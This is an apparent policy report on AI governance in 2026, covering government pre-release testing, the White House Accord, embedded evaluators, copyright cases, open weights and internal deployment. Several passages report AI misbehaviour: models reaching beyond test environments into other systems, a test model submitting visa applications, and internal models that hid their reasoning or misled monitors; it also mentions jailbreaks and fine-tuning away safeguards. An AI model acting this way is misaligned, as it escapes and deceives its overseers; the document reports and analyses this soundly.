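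Conner is certain that OpenAI had Anthropic's experience in mind. The timing makes that plausible, since refusing a request is risky when the same government has just taken a rival's best model off the market. But OpenAI had other reasons to agree. It already worked with government testers, and an early release to selected partners can give those partners time to fix flaws before attackers get the same tool. OpenAI said the government made a request, so the episode doesn't show what would have happened if the company had refused.

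### The White House Accord

Over the summer, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments, in some cases into other organisations' systems. On 29 September, Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which appears as SpaceX in later statements. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

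- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including whether it hacks systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external "auditor or evaluator" assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

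The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. The accord acknowledges that the measures may eventually belong in law. The signatories read it differently from some of Trump's advisers. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

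The accord had no deadlines until the White House announced some on 3 December. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "will aim to" hold a board committee meeting on compliance, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

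These deadlines are for setting up a process, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The standards are internal, so six companies could adopt six different minimums. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks, "Who audits the AI auditors?" Her firm sells accredited AI assurance, so she would gain from stricter qualifications, but the question is fair because the accord, as Mascellino describes it, requires only that the auditor be external and independent.

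The accord goes further than the laws of California and New York on one point, because six companies have promised the president the kind of outside evaluation that legislators in those states dropped. Companies can accept a promise more easily than a statute because they choose the auditor, help set the scope and pay no fine if they withdraw.

A White House task force oversees the accord. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs it, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Andrew Ferguson, is one of its vice chairs. In October the task force told AI companies to report rogue behaviour by their models and fix it immediately. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the instruction followed an incident in which an Anthropic model that was being tested submitted visa applications.

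The task force cannot fine a company that ignores it, but some of its members run agencies with enforcement powers. The FTC, for instance, can sue a company that deceives consumers, which might cover advertising an audit the company never commissioned. The task force may also be short-lived. It had 120 days to do its work when it adopted its charter on 15 October, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). Unless Trump extends that period, it will end about two weeks after the accord's last deadline.

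### Evaluators inside the companies

Two of the signatories had already begun to give outsiders access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

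OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. But the government can compel a bank to show examiners its records, whereas METR's staff are there by agreement with the company. The company also has the right to redact the report. It may have good reason to remove details that would help an attacker, but it could also hide an embarrassing result, and readers cannot always tell which it has done. METR does work with both companies, so it may notice when one is less open than the other.

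The table compares the terms of these arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who can change it | What is public | What happens on refusal | Whether later developers inherit it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing framework | The president and the agencies | The order, but not the framework or the threshold | No official penalty | Yes, if the NSA decides that their model is covered |
| Export-control directive | The Commerce Department | Anthropic's account and remarks by officials | Civil or criminal penalties | No general rule, but the department could use the power again |
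| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | Officials and OpenAI | OpenAI's announcement | Unknown | Only as an example |
| White House Accord | The White House and the signatories | The text and the deadlines | No legal penalty, but public embarrassment | Only if they sign |
| Embedded evaluators | The company and the evaluator | The announcements and redacted reports | No legal penalty | No |

The accord could still affect developers that never sign it, because a plaintiff suing one of them for negligence could cite the six signatories' use of outside auditors.

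### Whether this is licensing in practice

A president cannot require a licence without authority from Congress or the Constitution, but Conner argues that the administration has created the functional equivalent because it now determines what standards the most powerful models must meet, who gets them early and when companies may release them. *What Should Be Done* (2026), which the right-leaning think tank FAI published on the day GPT-5.6 launched, reached a similar conclusion, so the argument does not come only from the president's opponents. The paper's author had already called the June order a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" when Trump signed it.

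The argument that informal deals take the place of legislation depends on what happens to a company that refuses one. Before 12 June, a developer could decline a government review and release its model anyway. After that date, it knew the Commerce Department could take the model away within hours.

Only two episodes support the claim, though, and they occurred within a month of each other. Anthropic lost access to models it had already released, while OpenAI agreed to a request. In a true licensing system, every comparable model would wait for approval. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether later models such as GPT-6 Astra did, because the framework is secret. The evidence shows that the government can block a release and has been willing to do so, but not that every release needs its permission.

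A White House spokeswoman called the June order a "common-sense approach" that balanced innovation and security. The administration's defenders can also point to speed. The Commerce Department acted within days of Fable's release, when no frontier safety bill had passed Congress, and reversed itself in under three weeks, whereas a badly drafted statute can last for years. Some secrecy is defensible because publishing the hacking tests could help developers train their models to pass them, but that does not justify hiding who decides, how long a decision may take or how a company can challenge it.

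Critics object that such decisions are arbitrary. Saif Khan, a former adviser in the Biden administration, told Politico that the government had dismissed the risks and so had not prepared or hired the experts it needed, leaving an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" (quoted by PYMNTS). Conner also fears that a president could play favourites by approving one company's model while holding back a competitor's. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February. The request to OpenAI is some evidence that officials were not simply punishing Anthropic, but it was milder than the ban Anthropic received.

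Courts offer companies limited protection. Heath (2026) argues in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* that the June order relies on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking. The order gives nobody a right to sue over it. The main export-control statute, passed in 2018, exempts decisions made under it from the usual procedure for challenging a federal agency, though a company can still bring constitutional claims. An informal request is even harder to challenge because the company has formally agreed to it.

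Many critics accept that the government sometimes needs to stop a release. Anthropic supports such a power if the process is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (quoted in EIN Presswire, *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5*, 2026). Conner would add compulsory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* (Beier and MacCarthy, 2026) proposes licences based on independent audits, with automatic approval after a set time.

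Beier and MacCarthy also want Congress to hold export controls to the same standards as any new AI law. Otherwise, officials could use export controls to avoid the FRONTIER Act's time limits on emergency orders, and those limits might achieve little.

### What has become routine

Government testing before release is the most established of these practices. It began in 2024, has spread to many leading developers and survived a change of president. The government has used export controls to withdraw a model only once, and GPT-5.6 is the only clear case of it asking a company to limit a release. The accord's audits have not begun, and the arrangements for embedded evaluators are only weeks old. It is too early to call most of these practices entrenched, although Bailey is right that each improvised decision gives officials a precedent for the next.

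Voluntary arrangements do not automatically become binding. Liu (2026), in *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, compares two from the Obama years. One is the voluntary cybersecurity framework that the standards agency NIST published in 2014. In 2016, officials reorganised the annual security audits of federal agencies around it. In 2017, an executive order and a budget office memo gave agencies 90 days to report on how they were applying the framework, and those that did badly risked losing funding for computer systems. Government contractors then adopted it, and states such as Ohio gave companies a defence in data breach lawsuits if they followed a recognised framework. The NIST framework is still voluntary for most private operators of critical infrastructure.

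The Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, a set of voluntary principles from 2012, did not make the same transition. The administration drafted a bill in 2015 to make the principles enforceable, but industry thought it was too strict, privacy groups thought it was full of loopholes, and nobody in Congress sponsored it. Liu attributes the difference to leverage, since the government controlled its agencies' budgets and its contractors' terms but was not Facebook's customer.

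Two cases are too few to establish a general pattern, but Liu's explanation suggests how the accord could gain force without Congress. The federal government is a major buyer of AI and could require every supplier to have the accord's four layers of control. A later developer that wanted federal business would then have to accept terms that six rivals had agreed on with the White House.

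## How investment and contracts settle a practice: training on copyrighted works

Private contracts can also turn a practice into something like a rule. Since 2023, AI developers have agreed to pay publishers hundreds of millions of dollars to use their text, while arguing in court that they may train models on such text for free. Each deal weakens that argument a little. But a ruling against the developers also becomes more costly as they release more models and gain more customers. Few unsettled questions about frontier AI have gone further through the courts than copyright, though it has little to do with safety.

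### Why training makes copies

A language model learns by predicting the next word in a huge quantity of text and adjusting its weights after each error. Before training starts, the developer has to download, clean and store the text, often making several copies. Copyright gives an owner the exclusive right to reproduce a work, so each copy of a copyrighted work needs permission or a legal exception, even if no human reads it.

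A developer might train a model lawfully and still infringe copyright when the finished model reproduces a newspaper article word for word. A model mostly holds statistical patterns, but it can memorise some passages and repeat them.

### Models first, rulings later

The nonprofit Common Crawl has collected web pages since 2008 and lets anyone download them. When OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020, filtered Common Crawl text made up 60% of the training mix, and two collections of books made up another 16%. Later that year, volunteers released Books3, a set of nearly 200,000 books from a pirate site.

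Developers had some legal grounds for confidence. In 2015 a federal appeals court had allowed Google to scan millions of library books without permission, because Google used the scans for a search tool that showed readers only snippets. But no court had yet considered a model that writes new text.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and two months later Microsoft announced a multibillion-dollar investment in the company. Most of the major lawsuits followed, including one from the Authors Guild in September 2023 and one from *The New York Times* that December. The US Copyright Office opened its inquiry in August 2023. In May 2025 it reported that some training uses may qualify for an exception and others may not, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*. A court issued the first American ruling on the question, according to the law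 firm Ballard Spahr (2025), in February 2025, more than four years after GPT-3.

Regulatory silence explains only part of this sequence. Developers had made mass copying routine before anyone asked the US government for a decision. Congress's silence mattered more after 2022, when legislators knew about the dispute and left it to the courts.

### Robots.txt and opt-outs

In 1994 the software engineer Martijn Koster proposed that website owners post a file called robots.txt, listing the pages that automated programs called crawlers should not visit. Search engines complied, and most sites allowed their crawlers because the search engines sent them readers. The file is only a request, and a crawler can ignore it and download the pages anyway.

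Developers adapted this convention after ChatGPT's launch. In August 2023 OpenAI published the name of its crawler, GPTBot, so that sites could block it. Google followed in September with a setting that keeps a site's text out of AI training without removing the site from search results. Many publishers used these controls. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) found that within about a year, sites had closed off roughly 5% of the text in one major training collection, and over 28% of the text from its most actively maintained sources.

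Robots.txt has several weaknesses as a private substitute for law. It has no effect on text a developer has already copied. Only the site's operator controls it, so a novelist cannot use it to keep crawlers away from a pirated copy of her book. An operator who wants to exclude particular crawlers also has to know their names.

Robots.txt also has little legal force in the United States. In December 2025 Judge Sidney Stein, who oversees the main group of copyright suits against OpenAI in New York, rejected a claim that ignoring the file breaks the federal law against circumventing access controls. Publishers are still testing related theories. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports that Canadian news publishers sued Anthropic in October 2026 for allegedly getting around their technological protection measures.

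Some site owners now block AI crawlers instead of asking them to stay away. In July 2025 Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for a large share of the web, began blocking AI crawlers on new customers' sites unless the owner agrees to let them in. The law had not changed, but for these customers Cloudflare had reversed the older convention that a page is open to crawlers unless its owner objects.

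### Early decisions in Japan and the European Union

Under a 2018 amendment to Japan's copyright law, anyone, including a company, may copy works for data analysis if the purpose is not to let people enjoy the ideas or feelings the works express. The exception doesn't apply if the copying would unreasonably harm the owner's interests. Japan's cultural affairs agency gives the example of copying a database that its owner sells for data analysis. The statute gives owners no general right to opt out. Singapore adopted a similar exception in 2021, and contracts cannot override it.

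The European Union chose a different default in a 2019 directive. Anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, unless the owner has expressly reserved that right. For works online, the reservation must be machine-readable. Research organisations may mine works for scientific purposes even if the owner has reserved the right. Member states had until June 2021 to put these rules into national law.

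Both governments acted at the early stage of the Collingridge dilemma, when developers could still adapt easily but nobody had seen a chatbot that could write a passable novel. European legislators were thinking mainly of people who search texts for patterns, and copyright owners still dispute whether the exception covers generative models. In November 2025 a Munich court partly sided with the owners, ruling that OpenAI could not rely on the exception for song lyrics that its models had memorised.

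Since August 2025, the AI Act has also required companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to adopt a policy for respecting opt-outs and publish a summary of their training data. Recital 106, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, states that a developer should respect EU copyright rules wherever it trained the model, so that nobody gains an advantage from laxer rules elsewhere. *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight* (Constantin, 2026) contrasts this recital with the American government's view that training is fair use and a matter of national security. A recital guides interpretation but is not binding by itself, so a developer that trained its model in Virginia can still contest whether the EU's rules apply to that training.

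The 2019 directive required machine-readable opt-outs but did not choose a format. Robots.txt, an informal convention from 1994, came to serve that purpose. The copyright chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice commits signatories to use crawlers that follow robots.txt, so following it is now one way for a company to show that it complies with EU law.

### Indecision in Britain

Since 2014, British law has allowed text and data analysis without permission only for non-commercial research. In 2022 ministers proposed to extend this to any purpose, then dropped the plan when the creative industries objected. In December 2024 they opened a consultation in which they favoured an EU-style opt-out, and musicians and authors protested again. In 2025 Parliament told ministers to publish an economic assessment and a report within nine months, but did not change the rule. In March 2026 ministers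 said they no longer had a preferred option.

British silence therefore leaves a fairly strict rule in place. A company would probably need licences to train a commercial model in Britain, but it can avoid this by training the model elsewhere. Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes an image generator, in London, but dropped its claim about training in 2025 because it lacked evidence that the training had happened in Britain. Australia's government decided the question in October 2025 by ruling out a text-and-data-mining exception, but this does not cover models trained abroad either.

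### The four fair use factors

The United States has no specific exception for AI training. Developers rely on fair use, a general defence that lets people copy without permission in some circumstances. Judges weigh four factors set out in the Copyright Act, which Maynard, Reichman and colleagues (2025) list in their analysis of the Ross case:

- The purpose and character of the use. A commercial purpose counts against the copier. A "transformative" use, with a new purpose or character, counts in its favour.
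- The nature of the work. Copyright protects a novel more strongly than a table of facts.
- The amount copied, compared with the whole work and with what the copier needed.
- The effect on the potential market for the work.

The first and fourth factors usually decide the outcome. A judge weighs all four together, so the same act of copying can be fair use for one product but not for another.

### Bartz v. Anthropic

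Anthropic downloaded more than seven million books from pirate sites. It later bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned the pages. Three authors sued, and in June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled separately on each kind of copying.

Judge Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that its pirated library was not (Techdirt, *Judge Alsup*, 2025). He called the training "exceedingly transformative" and compared the authors' complaint about competing books to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well. He also found it fair to scan purchased books, because Anthropic had only replaced a paper copy with a digital one. Anthropic had kept the pirated books as a general collection, whether or not it used a given book for training.

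Alsup then let the authors sue on behalf of a large class of copyright owners, which gave Anthropic a strong reason to settle. American law allows damages of $750 to $30,000 per infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For the roughly 482,000 books in the eventual settlement, damages could have ranged from about $360 million to $72 billion.

Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book. Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that a new judge, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, gave final approval on 20 July 2026, by which time authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of the books. The first payments, about 70% of each award, were scheduled for the week of 23 November, according to the official settlement website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement.

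The settlement required Anthropic to destroy the pirated files but not the models. It covered past conduct and gave the company no licence for future training. It also ended the case before an appeals court could review Alsup's ruling that training was fair use.

### Kadrey v. Meta

Two days after Alsup's decision, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled in the same federal district that Meta had made fair use of 13 authors' books. He stressed that the authors had lost because they presented too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. He thought developers would often lose in other cases.

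Chhabria's main concern was market dilution. A model trained on romance novels could produce thousands of new ones, and readers who bought those would buy fewer novels by humans, even if no machine-written book copied a sentence. Alsup had dismissed this kind of harm, but Chhabria thought it could be the most important issue in a case about generative AI.

The two judges also treated piracy differently. Meta had downloaded books from pirate libraries too, but Chhabria regarded the downloads as a step towards a transformative use and didn't treat their source as decisive. He left open a separate claim that Meta had shared pirated files while downloading them.

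### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

The start-up Ross Intelligence built a legal search engine to compete with Thomson Reuters' Westlaw. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the legal points in a judgment. Ross asked for a licence to train its system on Westlaw, and Thomson Reuters refused, as the law firm Skadden recounts in *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025).

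Ross then hired a contractor, LegalEase, which wrote about 25,000 training memos. Each contained a legal question and four to six passages from judgments, graded from great to irrelevant. LegalEase based many of the questions on Westlaw headnotes. Ross trained its search engine on these memos to recognize which passages answer a question well. The engine never generated text or showed users a headnote.

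The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, left most of the fair use dispute to a jury in 2023, then changed his mind in February 2025 and ruled for Thomson Reuters. The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit agreed on 29 September 2026. Judge Montgomery-Reeves wrote for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026) that the dispute was "no more than an ordinary copyright case" about a company that copied a rival's material for a very similar purpose.

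*Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the court's reasoning. Ross argued that training gave the headnotes a new purpose. The judges looked at the purpose of the finished product, found that both companies helped people find relevant law, and called the use "minimally transformative, at best". Ross could also have written its questions from about ten million judgments that nobody owned. It used the headnotes because that was quicker, but the court said that "ease is not a justification for copying".

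| Factor | Bartz (training only) | Kadrey | Ross (appeal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Highly transformative, favours Anthropic | Highly transformative, favours Meta | Same purpose as Westlaw, favours Thomson Reuters |
| Nature of the work | Expressive books, favours the authors | Expressive books, favours the authors | Largely factual, slightly favours Ross |
| Amount | Whole books, but reasonably necessary, favours Anthropic | Whole books, but reasonably necessary, favours Meta | More than Ross needed, favours Thomson Reuters |
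| Market effect | Training does not replace the books, favours Anthropic | Too little evidence of harm, favours Meta | A substitute for Westlaw, favours Thomson Reuters |

The decision is the first by a US appeals court on AI training, but it offers limited guidance on chatbots because Ross's system was not generative and competed directly with the source of its training data. A chatbot trained on millions of novels has a much better claim that its use serves a new purpose, but a developer that trains on news articles and then sells news summaries looks more like Ross. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect parties to test the reasoning in pending AI cases almost immediately.

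The ruling may also change. Ross has asked the full Third Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the three judges "asked the wrong question" at every turn (quoted in Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*). Authors Alliance, a writers' group, argues in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, which denies copyright to wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways.

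### The case against OpenAI

The consolidated suits against OpenAI and Microsoft test generative AI more directly. On 1 September 2026, as Judge Stein prepared to consider whether he could rule without a trial, the US Department of Justice told him that training language models on copyrighted works is fair use. It called the dilution theory "deeply flawed" because the theory counts harm from works that copy nothing (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026, *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits*). The copyright scholar Sag thinks the department mostly got the law right and highlights its distinction between training and any infringing output a model later produces (Sag, 2026, *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*).

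With the department's filing, the government took a side, without a vote in Congress, on a question it had left to the courts. The filing does not bind the judge. In October the news organisations urged him to reject the companies' position, which they said would let technology companies freely copy entire articles (Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*). Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the publishers' claims involve 10.8 million works and that the publishers were still waiting for a decision on 2 November.

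### How licences help to create the right they pay for

In *Risk Aversion and Rights Accretion in Intellectual Property Law* (2007), the law professor James Gibson explained how copyright can expand without any legislator or judge intending it. Fair use is vague, and the penalties for guessing wrong are severe, so cautious people buy licences for uses that may well be legal. When judges later consider the fourth fair use factor, the effect on the market for the work, they see that people pay for such uses and conclude that copying without payment harms a market. A use that was probably fair then needs a licence, and cautious people start paying for the next doubtful use.

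Suppose a developer believes it has a 90% chance of winning a suit that could cost it $1 billion. Its expected loss is $100 million, so a $50 million licence is worth buying. But the next judge sees only the $50 million price for training data, not the developer's belief that it probably owed nothing.

Photocopying shows how this can happen. In 1973 a federal court ruled that two government medical institutions could copy journal articles for researchers without paying. Publishers then set up the Copyright Clearance Center, which sold permission to photocopy. In 1994 an appeals court ruled against the oil company Texaco, whose scientists had copied journal articles for their files, partly because Texaco could by then have bought a licence. A dissenting judge called the argument circular, because publishers lose a licence fee only if the law requires a licence. The comparison is imperfect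 because Texaco was a business and the earlier defendants were public bodies, but the new market clearly mattered to the court.

American judges disagree about whether the same reasoning applies to AI. Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count lost fees for training licences, and Chhabria gave circularity as his reason. In Ross, by contrast, Bibas held in 2025 that an effect on a potential market for AI training data "is enough", as Ballard Spahr quotes him. The Third Circuit described the market for licensing headnotes to train AI as "rapidly developing" and noted that Thomson Reuters already trained its own AI tools on them, according to Mills. According to the law firm Sterne Kessler, the market harms argued on appeal included harm to a licensing market, with Ross's payments to a third party as evidence that the market existed.

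The appeal court relied on Ross's similar purpose and its plan to replace Westlaw as well as on the licensing market, so Mills goes too far in reading the decision as ruling out fair use wherever such a market exists or is emerging. A generative model would do better than Ross on at least the question of purpose. But the decision does give publishers appellate authority for counting a licensing market that has barely begun, and it gives developers a new reason to buy licences. Before the ruling, Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide* predicted that a win for Thomson Reuters would speed up licensing deals.

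AI developers don't quite fit Gibson's theory, in which cautious users such as film studios pay before they copy. The leading AI companies copied first and began to sign large deals after ChatGPT had made them lucrative targets for lawsuits, when training without permission was already standard. OpenAI's agreement with News Corp in May 2024, for example, was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years.

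These deals are also weaker evidence of a market for training licenses because they cover more than permission to train. News Corp's agreement also let OpenAI show its journalism in answers to users, and other deals provide access to archives or settle a lawsuit. A court would have to work out how much of the price was for permission to train. Developers' lawyers can make that harder by describing the payment in the contract as a fee for access.

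### How investment raises the cost of a ban

Spending on models pushes the law in the opposite direction, because it increases the future losses that a ban on training would cause. Developers would have to withdraw models and retrain them on less text, and their customers would have to replace products built on those models. A ban that would have disrupted some research projects in 2019 would have disrupted a large industry by 2026. The money already spent is not in itself a reason to permit training, because it cannot be recovered whatever a court decides.

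OpenAI made a version of this argument in evidence to a House of Lords committee, published in January 2024, saying that nobody could train today's leading models without copyrighted material. The Justice Department now makes it on the industry's behalf. Its lawyers wrote that requiring paid licences would "put U.S. AI companies at a competitive disadvantage" (Albanese 2026, *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief*). They also warned that constraining language models through a misreading of fair use would hinder "American prosperity and economic mobility" (quoted in MediaPost 2026, *Trump Admin To Court*).

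A defendant's investment is not one of the four fair use factors, though judges sometimes consider the public benefit of a use. Ross argued to the Third Circuit that a ruling against it would hold back AI, but it lost. But Ross had shut down its platform in 2021, citing the cost of the lawsuit, so no customers would have lost a product. Judge Stein has to rule on models in daily use, and the federal government argues that national security depends on them.

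He could rule against OpenAI without shutting anything down. American judges no longer automatically order infringers to stop, because of a 2006 Supreme Court decision on patents that other courts have extended to copyright. They can award damages and leave the two sides to agree on a price. So investment probably protects developers better from being banned than from having to pay.

### What became entrenched

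Training on copyrighted works appears to be an entrenched practice. Every leading developer does it, statutes in Japan and the EU allow it on certain terms, contracts set a price for it, and developers would have to rebuild their models to abandon it. No court in the three main American cases has ordered the destruction of a frontier model. Training without payment is less secure in the United States, because one appeals court has accepted an argument based on lost licences and the largest case is undecided.

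Copying from pirate libraries did not become entrenched, even though Anthropic and Meta both did it, partly because developers could buy and scan books cheaply instead. At an assumed price of $20 each, the 482,000 books in the Bartz settlement would have cost less than $10 million before scanning, compared with the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay. Anthropic had also begun buying and scanning books before the authors sued, so a ban on piracy did not threaten its business. Authors gain little from these purchases, because the sale of one copy of a novel earns its author one royalty, or none if the copy is second-hand.

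Judges Chhabria and Alsup disagreed about piracy, so the law on it is less certain than the size of the settlement suggests. The prospect of paying damages on every book in a pirate library may deter developers more than either ruling.

### Whether early rules changed what companies did

Developers had little to change under Japan's exception, since it permitted what American companies were already doing. The opt-out in the EU's copyright directive is a better test of whether a rule changes what developers do. Member states were due to have it in force by June 2021, yet OpenAI and Google offered publishers a way to refuse AI training only in August and September 2023. By then authors had begun to sue and the EU was negotiating the AI Act. The directive alone seems to have had little effect on the largest developers for two years.

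One likely reason is that the directive left owners to enforce their own rights. A newspaper could reserve the rights to its articles, but it had no practical way to learn whether a developer in California had copied them. The AI Act instead placed duties on developers, including publishing a summary of their training data, and set fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI then signed the Code of Practice, which includes a promise to follow robots.txt. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

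Lawsuits and pressure from publishers were pushing companies the same way, so the Act was not the only cause. Its timing also limited its effect, because an opt-out that a developer honours in 2025 keeps an article out of the next model but does not remove it from models trained earlier.

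## Practices that are hard to undo or hard to see: open weights, internal use and companion chatbots

Companies published model weights, used unreleased models in their own research and offered chatbots as companions before governments had decided what rules should apply. Courts can make a developer pay for training it finished years ago, but they can do much less about the death of a child or a dangerous model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

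### Open weights

A company that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can refuse requests, ban users, fix faults and switch the model off. If it publishes the weights, anyone with suitable computers can download the model, run it in private and alter it, and the company cannot delete those copies.

The start-up Runway published the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 in October 2022. Fourteen months later, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported links to images of child sexual abuse in the dataset used to train it and recommended that sites stop distributing versions without safeguards. Runway removed its copy from Hugging Face in August 2024, but other people had kept copies, and a replacement appeared on the same site.

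Users can also train a published model to drop its safeguards. In 2023, Gade and colleagues did this to one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200 (*BadLlama*). In June 2026, Anthropic could obey the Commerce Department's order on Fable and Mythos only because it had never published their weights. If it had, even an order issued on the day of release would have come too late.

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI asked the Commerce Department for advice on powerful models with published weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) replied in July 2024 with *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. NTIA considered restricting such weights, promoting them, or monitoring the models while keeping the capacity to respond to specific risks. It chose monitoring and advised against restrictions "at this time".

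NTIA emphasised the benefit of access, because small companies, researchers, nonprofits and individuals can adapt a published model instead of training their own. The law firm summary *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (Akin Gump, 2024) also lists transparency and reproducible research. NTIA weighed these benefits against "marginal risk", the danger that comes from publishing weights rather than from AI in general.

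Marginal risk is a sensible measure for a single release, but it can understate the combined risk of a series. If each year's open model makes an amateur slightly better at designing a pathogen than last year's did, five releases might together add a lot of risk even though each adds little.

NTIA admitted that its report offers "relatively little insight" into future models, according to *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (Nextgov, 2024). Given that uncertainty, waiting to gather evidence was reasonable, and better than neglect. But an agency that discovers a dangerous ability after a model's weights are published can only warn people and strengthen defences. To keep the option of restricting a model, the government has to test it before its developer publishes the weights.

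Since then, Chinese companies have published many of the strongest open models, beginning with DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. That July, the Trump administration went beyond NTIA's advice by telling agencies, in its AI Action Plan, to encourage open models. In September 2025, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested several DeepSeek models. When testers used a common trick for bypassing safeguards, one model complied with 94% of clearly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. NTIA had recommended this kind of monitoring, but the weights were already public and their developer was in China.

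An American restriction on open weights in 2024 would mainly have stopped Meta and other American companies from publishing their models. It would not have bound DeepSeek, so the harm caused by waiting is probably smaller than the spread of open models suggests.

Character.AI cut its costs by adapting open models instead of developing its own, according to court filings described in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Such businesses would lose something if governments restricted new open-weight releases, which makes the practice of releasing weights harder to change.

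The best-documented harm is sexual imagery. In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, reported that users of one dark-web forum had posted more than 20,000 AI-generated images in a month. Its analysts examined about 11,000 of them and judged nearly 3,000 to be criminal. There is much less evidence that open language models have contributed to mass-casualty attacks.

A rule adopted after a model's weights are released can still punish people who misuse the model, require websites to remove copies, and set conditions for the next release. SB 53 already counts publishing weights as deployment, because it defines deploying a model as making it available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software" (California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025)). It therefore requires the developer of a frontier model to publish a transparency report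 by the time it releases the weights, but it does not prohibit the release.

Stricter conditions could cover the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed material about biological threats before training small models. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of later training meant to restore that knowledge, though they could still use dangerous information supplied by a user. Such conditions cannot make a model safer once people have downloaded it.

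### Internal use

A company can also use a powerful model for months without releasing it. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) reports that OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. It also cites a METR estimate that in early 2026 the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones.

Much of product safety law takes effect when a company sells something, because that is when people outside the company can get hurt. Kwon and Casper (2026) argue in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that this approach suits frontier AI poorly. Developers' staff often use "helpful-only" versions of a model, which comply with any request. They may also let a model read private code, change experiments or start training runs, none of which a public chatbot can do on its developer's servers. Internal models also help build their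 successors, so decisions that no outsider sees affect later public products.

In November 2026, more than two dozen people told Axios about internal debates over unreleased models (*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills, 2026). They said many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed the strongest of these models could be released safely. Some people proposed keeping future frontier models for internal use, and others wanted companies to stop training new ones. The sources described models that were hard to contain in tests and sometimes hid their reasoning or gave monitors a false account of it.

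The sources are anonymous and the article gives no measurements, so readers cannot tell how often this happens. The public has to learn about it from leaks.

Internal use has large benefits too. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Keeping a model inside the company also keeps it away from criminals. But an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The model could still act on its own, or an employee could misuse it.

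If companies respond to dangerous abilities by withholding models, laws that apply only on release will miss the models that most need attention. Existing laws extend only slightly beyond release.

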